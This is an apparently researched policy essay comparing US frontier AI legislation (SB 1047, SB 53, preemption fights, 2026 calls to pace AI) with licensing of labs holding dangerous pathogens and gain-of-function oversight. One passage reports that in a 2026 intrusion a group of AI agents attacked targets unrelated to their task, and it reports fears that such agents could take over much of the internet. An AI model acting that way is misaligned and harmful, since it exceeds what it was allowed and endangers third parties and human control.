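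California's state assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Many people in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents. A year earlier, OpenAI had publicly advocated licensing the most powerful models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where the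 technology was heading.

Newsom's point about size was fair. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though its full development cost was probably much higher. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, has the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from its main duties. If size had been his decisive objection, he should have disliked SB 53 even more. The main difference between the bills was how much they required of developers.

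SB 53 became lighter still on its way through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes that legislators made in response to opposition, including these:

- They dropped independent audits, which were to begin in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
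- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They took risk assessments of internal use out of the public disclosures, leaving confidential summaries for the state.

The change to incident reporting looks unfortunate in hindsight because nobody was hurt in the intrusions of summer 2026. New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. CSIS found that earlier versions required outside evaluation and barred developers from deploying high-risk models, and that both provisions were removed before the governor signed it.

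CSIS compared state bills and concluded that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. It suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", since other states moved quickly towards its final, less controversial text. This is the best evidence that industry influence held the rules back. If legislatures require only what leading companies already do, regulation will lag behind the technology almost by definition.

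The amendments show that legislators listened to industry, but not whether pressure or a good argument persuaded them. Industry was also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Illinois then kept mandatory audits in its law despite the companies' objections. Copying existing practice also has the advantage that lawmakers know companies can comply.

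### The fight over preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined ways to restrict federal funding to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light national law that would preempt state AI laws.

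The most ambitious attempt in Congress came on 4 June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page bill would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

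The two representatives introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even during development. Nothing now in force in the United States explicitly gives an official that power.

Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a company facing fifty different laws may spend more effort on compliance than on safety, and that frontier models cross state borders as soon as they go online. California accepts a version of this reasoning, since SB 53 bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models. But the state laws on frontier AI are so similar that the burden is probably smaller than one would expect from the number of states.

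Opponents worry that Congress will replace the state laws with something weaker. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government, with states free to go further (ARI, 2026).

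The dispute hasn't stopped states from legislating. New York and Illinois both completed their laws while it was going on. It has probably done more to delay a federal law. Many supporters of national standards won't accept preemption, and many supporters of preemption would settle for light standards, so a bill that combines the two can lose votes on both sides.

### Was it right to wait?

Some people think the lag was not a failure, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 would have targeted the wrong things. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto of SB 1047, saying the bill would have stifled innovation while work on regulating AI was in its infancy. Amodei, who takes the risks seriously, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had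 little to study with the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Some evidence supports this view. The EU had to rework its law when generative models arrived. An early draft of the RAISE Act had a special category for models made by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one), probably because of the excitement over DeepSeek. Legislators later removed the category, and CSIS points out that it might have missed small, powerful models made by other techniques.

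Another worry is that early rules protect the companies already in the lead. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors that a newcomer can't, and it can lobby for rules that match what it already does. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He wants governments to write and enforce the rules themselves instead of letting the industry shape them, and he doesn't conclude that they should wait. Revenue thresholds partly address the worry, since a start-up with few sales is exempt from the main duties in California and New York.

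The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in the assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. The case for waiting is good for detailed technical standards, which are expensive to get wrong, but much weaker for incident reports, outside audits and access for government testers. Those measures would have helped produce the evidence people were waiting for, and would have cost relatively little if the danger had turned out to be small.

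### Changed minds in 2026

Opinion shifted quickly once models became more capable. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". By the time the executive order appeared in June, the review had become voluntary.

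More than 1,100 employees of AI companies went further on 28 July, when they signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request carries some weight because they know the technology well and many presumably have a financial interest in its success. However, it isn't evidence of what their colleagues who didn't sign believe.

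Amodei took up the phrase in September and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind since 2023 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face intrusion, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

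The first step in his plan is outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to accept at once. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, though some of this coordination would need government support to be legal. The last is agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf.

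Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies. Karpf replied that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and they would achieve little without the threat of heavy fines.

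## How are laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens licensed?

The United States has licensed laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens since 2003. Any organisation that wants to keep one of these pathogens must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, no matter who owns or funds it. According to the program's annual report for 2024, 230 organisations had registered by the end of that year. Most were universities and government laboratories, but 39 were for-profit companies, and a rule imposed only as a condition of funding might not have covered them.

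Congress ordered the current rules in 2002, the year after anthrax spores mailed to journalists and politicians killed five people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) enforces them for threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, enforces them for threats to farming. The main rules are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the federal regulations, online as eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*. Parallel rules cover pathogens of animals (Title 9, Part 121) and plants (Title 7, Part 331).

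### How a pathogen gets on the list

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to keep a list of agents and toxins that could pose "a severe threat to public health and safety". The list has 36 entries, including the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. The Secretary of Agriculture keeps similar lists for agents that threaten only animals or plants. Another eight agents, including the anthrax bacterium, threaten both people and animals, so both departments regulate them.

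Officials review the list every two years. The last review began with a proposal in January 2024, and its changes took effect a year later. Officials removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock, even though more CDC-supervised laboratories had registered for them than for any other agent. They also moved the Nipah virus into Tier 1, the group they think carries the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. About half of the registered organisations have permission for a Tier 1 agent.

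A laboratory falls under the rules if it holds any quantity of a living microbe on the list. Many of the toxins are regulated only above a set amount per lead scientist, such as 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. Part 73 also covers genetically modified versions of listed agents and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain, but the exclusion ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. In 2024 the Department of Agriculture's side of the program received one new exclusion request, for a weakened African swine fever virus, and refused it.

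Hospital laboratories may unintentionally acquire a select agent in a patient's sample. They don't have to register if they report the discovery, keep the sample secure, and destroy it or send it to a registered laboratory, usually within seven days. Without this exemption, almost any hospital that tests blood might need a licence.

### Registration covers the work as well as the microbe

An applicant must identify the rooms and the agents, name everyone who will have access, and describe the planned work. It must also appoint a "responsible official", who has the authority to enforce the rules, is physically present at the site, and inspects every registered space at least once a year. The program sends its own inspectors before it issues a certificate. The certificate covers specific agents and activities at one location and lasts at most three years.

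Because the certificate specifies activities, a laboratory needs permission to change its research. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments, about four for each registered organisation, and 551 of them altered the description of existing work. The amendments require a lot of paperwork, but they let officials learn about changes in the research before they happen.

Getting the first certificate can take years. Of the 15 applications the program considered in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, and one that it approved had been waiting since 2019. The program doesn't give reasons for the delays, which could be due to either unfinished buildings or slow officials. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) interviewed three former CDC officials for *Catching bugs*, a study for IAPS, and learned that some laboratories never complete registration.

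### Background checks and their limits

Nobody may handle a select agent, or be able to get hold of one, without federal approval. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records for disqualifying facts, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, or being in the country unlawfully. Approval lasts for up to three years, and 8,902 people had it at the end of 2024. That year, the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, four of whom appealed unsuccessfully.

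A records check won't catch a scientist who has bad intentions but no record. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must therefore make their own assessment of each person before granting access, and monitor them afterwards. Staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could make it unsafe for them to work with the agents. The laboratory must also hold an annual briefing on how to recognise suspicious behaviour by insiders.

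### Security plans for vials and computers

Each laboratory writes three plans, for security, biosafety and incidents, and must test each with a drill or exercise at least once a year. The security plan is based on an assessment of the site, and more dangerous agents require more protection. All select agents need locked storage and controlled access. Tier 1 agents need at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do.

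The strictest requirements are for smallpox. A laboratory that holds the virus needs guards on site at all times and four barriers, including a perimeter fence. Anyone with unescorted access must have a Top Secret security clearance.

Part 73 also requires laboratories to update their software, block malicious code, and limit each employee to the files and equipment their job requires. These rules mainly protect the systems that control entry to the laboratory and the records of what it holds. They would need to be much stronger for an AI developer, because model weights are themselves computer files.

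### Four biosafety levels, partly law and partly advice

The biosafety plan deals with accidents. Laboratories in the United States generally base theirs on the four levels in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual published by the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. Each level adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions | Organisations registered for select agent work, 2024 |
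|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Hand washing, ordinary benches | None listed |
| 2 | Cause disease, moderate danger | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that may splash or create droplets | 65 |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | Air that flows inwards, two sets of doors, cabinets for all open work | 181 |
| 4 | Often fatal, often with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, isolated rooms | 8 |

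The figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program, and some organisations have laboratories at more than one level. A biosafety level describes how to contain an accident, while Tier 1 reflects the risk that somebody will misuse the agent. Of the 65 organisations with laboratories at level 2, 48 had permission for Tier 1 agents. One Tier 1 agent, botulinum toxin, is extremely poisonous but doesn't spread from person to person, so keeping it locked up matters more than wearing an air-supplied suit.

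The manual isn't binding in itself. Part 73 requires a biosafety plan "commensurate with the risk" and precautions sufficient to contain the agent, but a laboratory only "should consider" the manual when it writes the plan. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), a report for members of Congress, also classes the manual as guidelines.

For a registered laboratory, though, the guidance is closer to law than it looks. Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe checklists, based on the manual, that laboratories have to follow, and the program approves laboratories for work at a particular level. A laboratory that wanted to use other methods would have to convince its inspectors that they were good enough. If a laboratory holds only unlisted microbes, Part 73 doesn't apply, and the manual is advice unless a funder or another law makes it compulsory.

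### Experiments that need their own permission

Registration isn't enough for some kinds of research. eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, which is section 73.13 of the regulations, requires separate approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services before anyone does the following:

- gives a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
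- makes artificial DNA containing the genes for an exceptionally lethal toxin, defined as one that kills half of the animals exposed to less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight
- combines SARS-CoV, the virus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic, with SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19, by giving one of them genes that help the other cause disease

Scientists must follow any conditions attached to the approval. They also may not keep the products of an unapproved experiment, even if somebody else did the work. Of the toxins on the health list, only botulinum toxin is lethal enough to meet the second definition. The parallel rules for plant pathogens also cover resistance to chemicals.

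Such requests are rare. The program received two in 2024, both to make versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them. But Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a count of about ten experiments that the program had prevented by late 2021.

Most of Part 73 controls who may possess something, but section 73.13 controls what a scientist may try to make. For example, a laboratory can hold SARS-CoV-2 without registering because the virus isn't on the list, but the SARS rule requires the laboratory to get permission before its scientists add the SARS genes. Officials introduced this rule in November 2021 and put the resulting hybrids on the list at the same time.

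Unlike the funding conditions on gain-of-function research, the restrictions in section 73.13 apply equally to a university with a federal grant and a company spending its own money. This makes them one of the closest precedents for requiring permission for a particular piece of AI research, whoever pays for it.

But none of the section's three categories covers making a virus more contagious, which is one of the main worries about gain-of-function research. If a registered laboratory wanted to do that to a listed virus, it would probably have to amend its registration first, so officials would at least learn of the plan. If the virus were unlisted, the laboratory might not have to tell the program anything.

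### Visits, shipments and accidents

Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any records that relate to the work. They made 196 inspections in 2024, a little under one for each registered organisation. Of these, 141 were mainly for verification, which concentrates on the parts of a registration where compliance problems are most likely, and 24 were mainly full reviews before a renewal. Employees can also report problems anonymously to government inspectors general, though these offices have received at most five reports a year since 2015.

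The program must approve each transfer of a select agent in advance, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The approval lapses after 30 days. If a package is more than 48 hours late, or damaged badly enough that the agent might have escaped, the recipient has to notify the program immediately. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024, half as many as in 2015. The number of registered organisations fell from 291 to 230, which may explain some of the decline.

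Laboratories must also report any theft, loss or release as soon as they discover it, and submit a full form within seven days. Releases include exposures inside the laboratory, such as when a worker pricks a finger with a contaminated needle. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases made anyone ill. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth case the laboratory later recovered the agent.

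Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 release reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment as a precaution. Many exposures probably happen because staff at ordinary diagnostic laboratories don't yet know what is in a sample. Licensing can't prevent such accidents, but regulators learn about them because laboratories without a licence must also report releases.

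### Suspension, fines and prison

When inspectors find serious problems, a laboratory can volunteer for a corrective action plan, with deadlines and technical help from the program. If it declines, it normally has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension or revocation. Officials can also suspend all or part of a registration if they think this is necessary to protect public health. The laboratory must then stop using the agent immediately, secure it, and follow instructions on what to do with it.

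A laboratory has 30 days to appeal, but a revocation stays in force until the government makes its final decision. This is stricter than Canada's ordinary procedure, in which asking for a review pauses a suspension.

Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for an organisation, according to guidance from the Federal Select Agent Program. Some violations are also crimes. A U.S. congressional committee report gives a maximum of ten years in prison for illegal possession. Under the U.S. Code, sending a select agent to someone can bring up to five years in prison if the sender knows, or has good reason to believe, that the recipient hasn't registered.

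The program rarely suspends or revokes registrations. In 2024 it did neither, though it referred one organisation for a possible fine, and two organisations were following corrective action plans. But Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that it had suspended or revoked about ten registrations by 2016, when around 300 organisations were registered. They treat this as evidence that some laboratories would otherwise have carried on with risky work.

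### Canada's wider net

Because Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act also covers unlisted microbes that fit a risk group, it requires licences for a lot of work that the American program doesn't regulate. For example, SARS-CoV-2 and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis are both in Canada's Risk Group 3, but neither is on the American list.

The Canadian system also deals better with organisms that don't exist yet. As Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe it, an organisation that plans potentially dangerous research, including research on newly engineered pathogens, must assess the risks and explain how it will control them. The assessment covers the planning, the experiments and the use of the results. Canada still applies stricter rules to a list of known dangers, so its system combines a list with case-by-case judgment. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar combination for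 AI.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also consider Britain's system better than the American one at handling uncertain risks. One reason may be that British inspectors get more help from outside experts. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that the American program could learn from countries such as Britain in this respect. A former official whom Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed agreed, because inspectors often struggle to keep up with the newest research.

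However, wider coverage means that more laboratories need licences, including many whose work is fairly routine, and that someone has to judge research that doesn't match any entry on a list. Experts often disagree about how dangerous an engineered pathogen would be before anyone has made it. Canada's law lets officials ask about such an experiment, but they may still misjudge the danger.

### The trouble with naming dangers in advance

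Lists have advantages. A scientist can tell whether the rules apply by looking up the pathogen, and an inspector needs less expertise to work through a checklist than to assess an unfamiliar experiment. Clear rules are also fairer when breaking them can lead to prison.

The weakness of a list is that officials can only include what they know about, and they can be slow to add even that. The SARS virus caused an international epidemic in 2003, which made its danger clear, but it didn't join the American list until 2012. Laboratories that hadn't registered before then had until April 2013 to meet all the requirements.

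Engineered organisms are a harder problem. Part 73 still covers a listed virus after scientists modify it, but it can miss a microbe that was too mild to list until someone made it more dangerous. Officials closed a small part of this gap when they listed the SARS hybrids, but the listing names only one particular combination. Other changes to SARS-CoV-2 could make it more dangerous without bringing it under the program.

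Anderson-Samways and Acharya think engineered pathogens pose the greatest biological risk of a global catastrophe, so they regard this gap as a major failing. The funding conditions on gain-of-function research fill only part of the gap.

Reformers have proposed basing the American program more on risk and less on a fixed list, in some cases specifically to deal with engineered organisms. As of 2023, the government had not adopted these proposals, and the two researchers could not establish why. They suggest that CDC inspectors may lack the expertise to assess such risks, or that the agency may fear liability if it approves an experiment that goes wrong.

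## Who decides whether a dangerous virus experiment may go ahead?

Many experiments that could make an unlisted virus more dangerous fall outside the Select Agent Program. In the United States, the funder usually decides whether those experiments may go ahead. For much academic virology, that is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with penalties covers laboratory safety, and federal policy generally doesn't reach private research on unlisted pathogens. Since 1974, scientists and officials have tried a series of oversight arrangements, mostly conditions attached to grants.

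### The pause at the start of genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Some worried about what they might create. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have largely respected it.

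About 150 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH credits the guidelines with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research.

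The NIH Guidelines bind institutions that take NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Each institution must register a biosafety committee, which reviews and approves the containment and safety practices before the research begins. The institution must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Since June 2025, committees have had to publish their meeting minutes.

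A local committee knows the laboratory and can respond quickly. But many of its members work for the institution that receives the grant. The committee also mainly judges whether scientists can do an experiment safely, rather than whether the experiment is worth doing, a question that became hard to avoid in 2011.

NIH wants to replace the guidelines. Its August 2026 draft would extend the rules to naturally occurring microbes that cause human disease, and to toxins. According to NIH (2026), each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. Following the new policy would still be a condition of funding.

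### Two flu papers and another pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study flu because the animals' respiratory system resembles ours. H5N1 occasionally infects people but doesn't pass efficiently from one person to another, so a version that did could cause a pandemic.

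Supporters said the experiments identified mutations that health officials should look for in nature. Critics feared that the modified virus would escape or that somebody would copy the work. By then the teams had finished the experiments, so the dispute was mostly about publication. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, then dropped its objection after seeing revised versions. Both papers appeared in 2012.

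That January, leading flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year. As in 1974, the scientists stopped without a legal order, but this time the most controversial work was already complete.

The government responded with policies in 2012 and 2014 on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results somebody could misuse to do serious harm. These policies covered certain kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins. In October 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. The pause lasted more than three years.

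### Four projects in seven years

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, introduced a review framework. The framework mainly covered experiments that would make a potential pandemic pathogen more contagious or more harmful. NIH looked for such experiments among the proposals it was considering and referred them to an HHS panel. HHS asked the panel whether the research was ethically justifiable, among other things, and the panel recommended whether NIH should fund it and with what changes.

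NIH referred only four projects between 2018 and July 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three went ahead after researchers modified them or removed parts, and the fourth received no money. The department's record, ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, shows that the panel rejected the enhanced-pathogen work as proposed in two of the four.

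Britschgi (2025) complains in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unmodified. He is right about the number, but more of the experiments seem to have been modified than he says.

The panel's small count is hard to interpret. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by the dual-use policies, but most of that work probably didn't involve making a pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The NIH institute that funds infectious disease research let applicants remove the experiments that required a review, so they may have dropped some dangerous experiments that the panel never counted.

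More seriously, NIH decided which of its own projects the panel would see. Britschgi reports that NIH kept funding experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China during the 2014 pause, and that the panel never reviewed them after 2017. NIH officials have denied that this work met the definition of the paused research. An outside body could have settled such a dispute in advance, but the panel could only review what NIH sent it. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department standardise the terms it used to identify these projects, but the department hadn't done so by December 2025.

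### The 2025 order and the frozen grants

In May 2024, the White House published a policy that combined the dual-use rules and the 2017 review. Funding agencies would still have decided which projects needed the department's attention. Universities had a year to prepare, but the policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

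The order also required the office to write guidance for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement policy was ready. That policy was due on 2 September 2025. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and published it eight days later. A related policy on companies that make synthetic DNA was due in early August 2025. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it came out on 5 November 2026.

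NIH suspended funding for 40 projects in July 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for rules meant to prevent a pandemic.

Almost none of the suspended projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. He believed dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list.

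This is an allegation by a committed critic, and NIH has said it strongly supports the order. But the list suggests that asking grant offices to search their own projects, using a new and broad definition, may have led them to suspend fairly harmless work and miss some of the work that prompted the order.

### Seven outcomes instead of a list

The July 2026 policy, which the United States Government describes as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, defines dangerous gain-of-function research by its results. An experiment meets the first half of the definition if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the following:

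- making a biological agent's effects more harmful
- weakening useful immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- helping the agent resist treatment or prevention, or avoid detection
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues the agent infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

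The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. In theory, they could threaten all other life.

The second half of the definition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These are substantial harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Without this condition, the definition would cover a lot of ordinary biology. For instance, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test treatments. This changes which species the virus can infect, but it wouldn't usually endanger society.

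Both halves apply to any biological agent. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. Under the new policy, a scientist could not get federal money to make a mild, unlisted virus much more dangerous, even if no official had ever thought about that virus.

The policy also creates a category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a review. It covers experiments that could produce one of the seven outcomes and cause serious harm to society. Experts must think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The government will not fund an experiment if the risk of a dangerous outcome is "substantial", but the policy doesn't say what probability counts as "substantial"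 or "non-trivial".

The 2017 panel could recommend funding for a more dangerous virus if it thought the benefits justified the risk, whereas reviewers under the 2026 policy have to ensure that a project stays outside the banned category. However, a footnote says that a study's potential contribution to medicines or vaccines should still be weighed against the possible harm. The ban may therefore be less absolute than it sounds, depending on how reviewers use the footnote.

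### One proposal from application to laboratory

Imagine a virologist at an American university who wants NIH money to study why a bird virus sometimes infects mammals. Before she applies, she must decide whether her project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. She thinks one of her experiments might change which species the virus infects, so she declares the project potentially dangerous.

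Her university must have a review body of at least five people who understand this kind of research and have no conflict of interest. She works with them on a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

If NIH is considering the project for funding, the virologist and the review body write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the work out of the banned category. For example, the virologist might use a weakened strain or drop the most worrying experiment.

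NIH sends these documents to a single federal board that serves all the funding agencies. The policy calls for members with expertise in subjects such as microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The board should respond within 90 days "to the extent practicable". If the research is critical to national security or needed in a declared health or agricultural emergency, senior officials can request a 30-day review.

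Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Britschgi that while it was being written, people argued over whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final text offers them a faster review instead of an exemption.

The board recommends whether a project should go ahead, but NIH decides. NIH can't fund research that meets the policy's definition of banned work, but the policy is unclear about what happens if NIH and the board disagree on whether a project meets it. The board is independent of the scientist and of any single grant office, though the funding agencies set it up. Britschgi reports that making oversight independent of the department that pays for the research would require an act of Congress.

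Suppose the board supports the revised project and NIH funds it. The university's review body must check at least once a year that the virologist is following her plan, and NIH must approve any changes to it. Then one of her viruses spreads much more easily than anyone expected. If the work may now meet the definition of banned research, she must stop immediately and notify NIH, the review body and the university's designated official within 24 hours.

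If she fails to recognise or report the problem, she can lose her current federal funding and her eligibility for new life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may also treat her violation as the university's, so the university has a strong reason to supervise her. New awards should state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This term comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who defraud the government can owe three times its losses. A false statement on an application could therefore cost a university far more than the grant.

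The virologist could instead have declared at the start that her project posed no such danger. NIH staff would still have read her proposal, and the university would still have had to vouch for it. Each year, the federal board can audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative answers, with no minimum, so a wrong answer would have at least a 75% chance of not being audited that year. The system improves on the 2017 framework because outsiders can check some of the projects that nobody referred to them, but it still relies heavily on the judgment of a scientist who wants the grant.

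### Private money and computer designs

The policy can't stop privately funded work without a new statute, according to its first footnote. But a university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research in the field against the policy's definitions, no matter who pays for it, and report any qualifying work to its main federal funder once a year.

So if a foundation pays for a banned experiment at that university, the university has to report it but doesn't have to stop it, unless another law applies. A company without federal money doesn't even have to report such an experiment.

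Bills in Congress wouldn't necessarily change this. The Risky Research Review Act would create a board within the executive branch to review proposed federal funding for high-risk research. Another Senate bill would withhold federal grants from institutions that do certain experiments. GAO has recommended a single federal body to assess the combined risks of laboratories, including privately funded ones, that handle dangerous pathogens, but the government hadn't created one by December 2025.

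The other large gap is work done entirely on a computer. The policy doesn't prohibit researchers from using software, including AI, to design a new form of a virus unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

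There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because a computer file can't infect anybody and many harmless projects use the same software. But dangerous information is among the harms the policy is meant to prevent. A design for a more contagious virus could be such information, and copying it might be easier than stealing a vial.

The November policy on synthetic DNA covers the step from designing an organism to making it. Approved suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will eventually have to use these suppliers, so this rule is also tied to federal money. In June 2026, technology executives including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had called on lawmakers to make such screening mandatory.

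### Too strict and too lax

Many infectious disease specialists think the July policy will stop useful research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer buildings and training than prohibit work that could help prevent or treat illness. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

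The United States Government replies that it doesn't intend to impede basic or applied research, and that the policy allows scientists to develop medicines and vaccines. It also says that "a single, clear standard" has replaced several complex and subjective policies.

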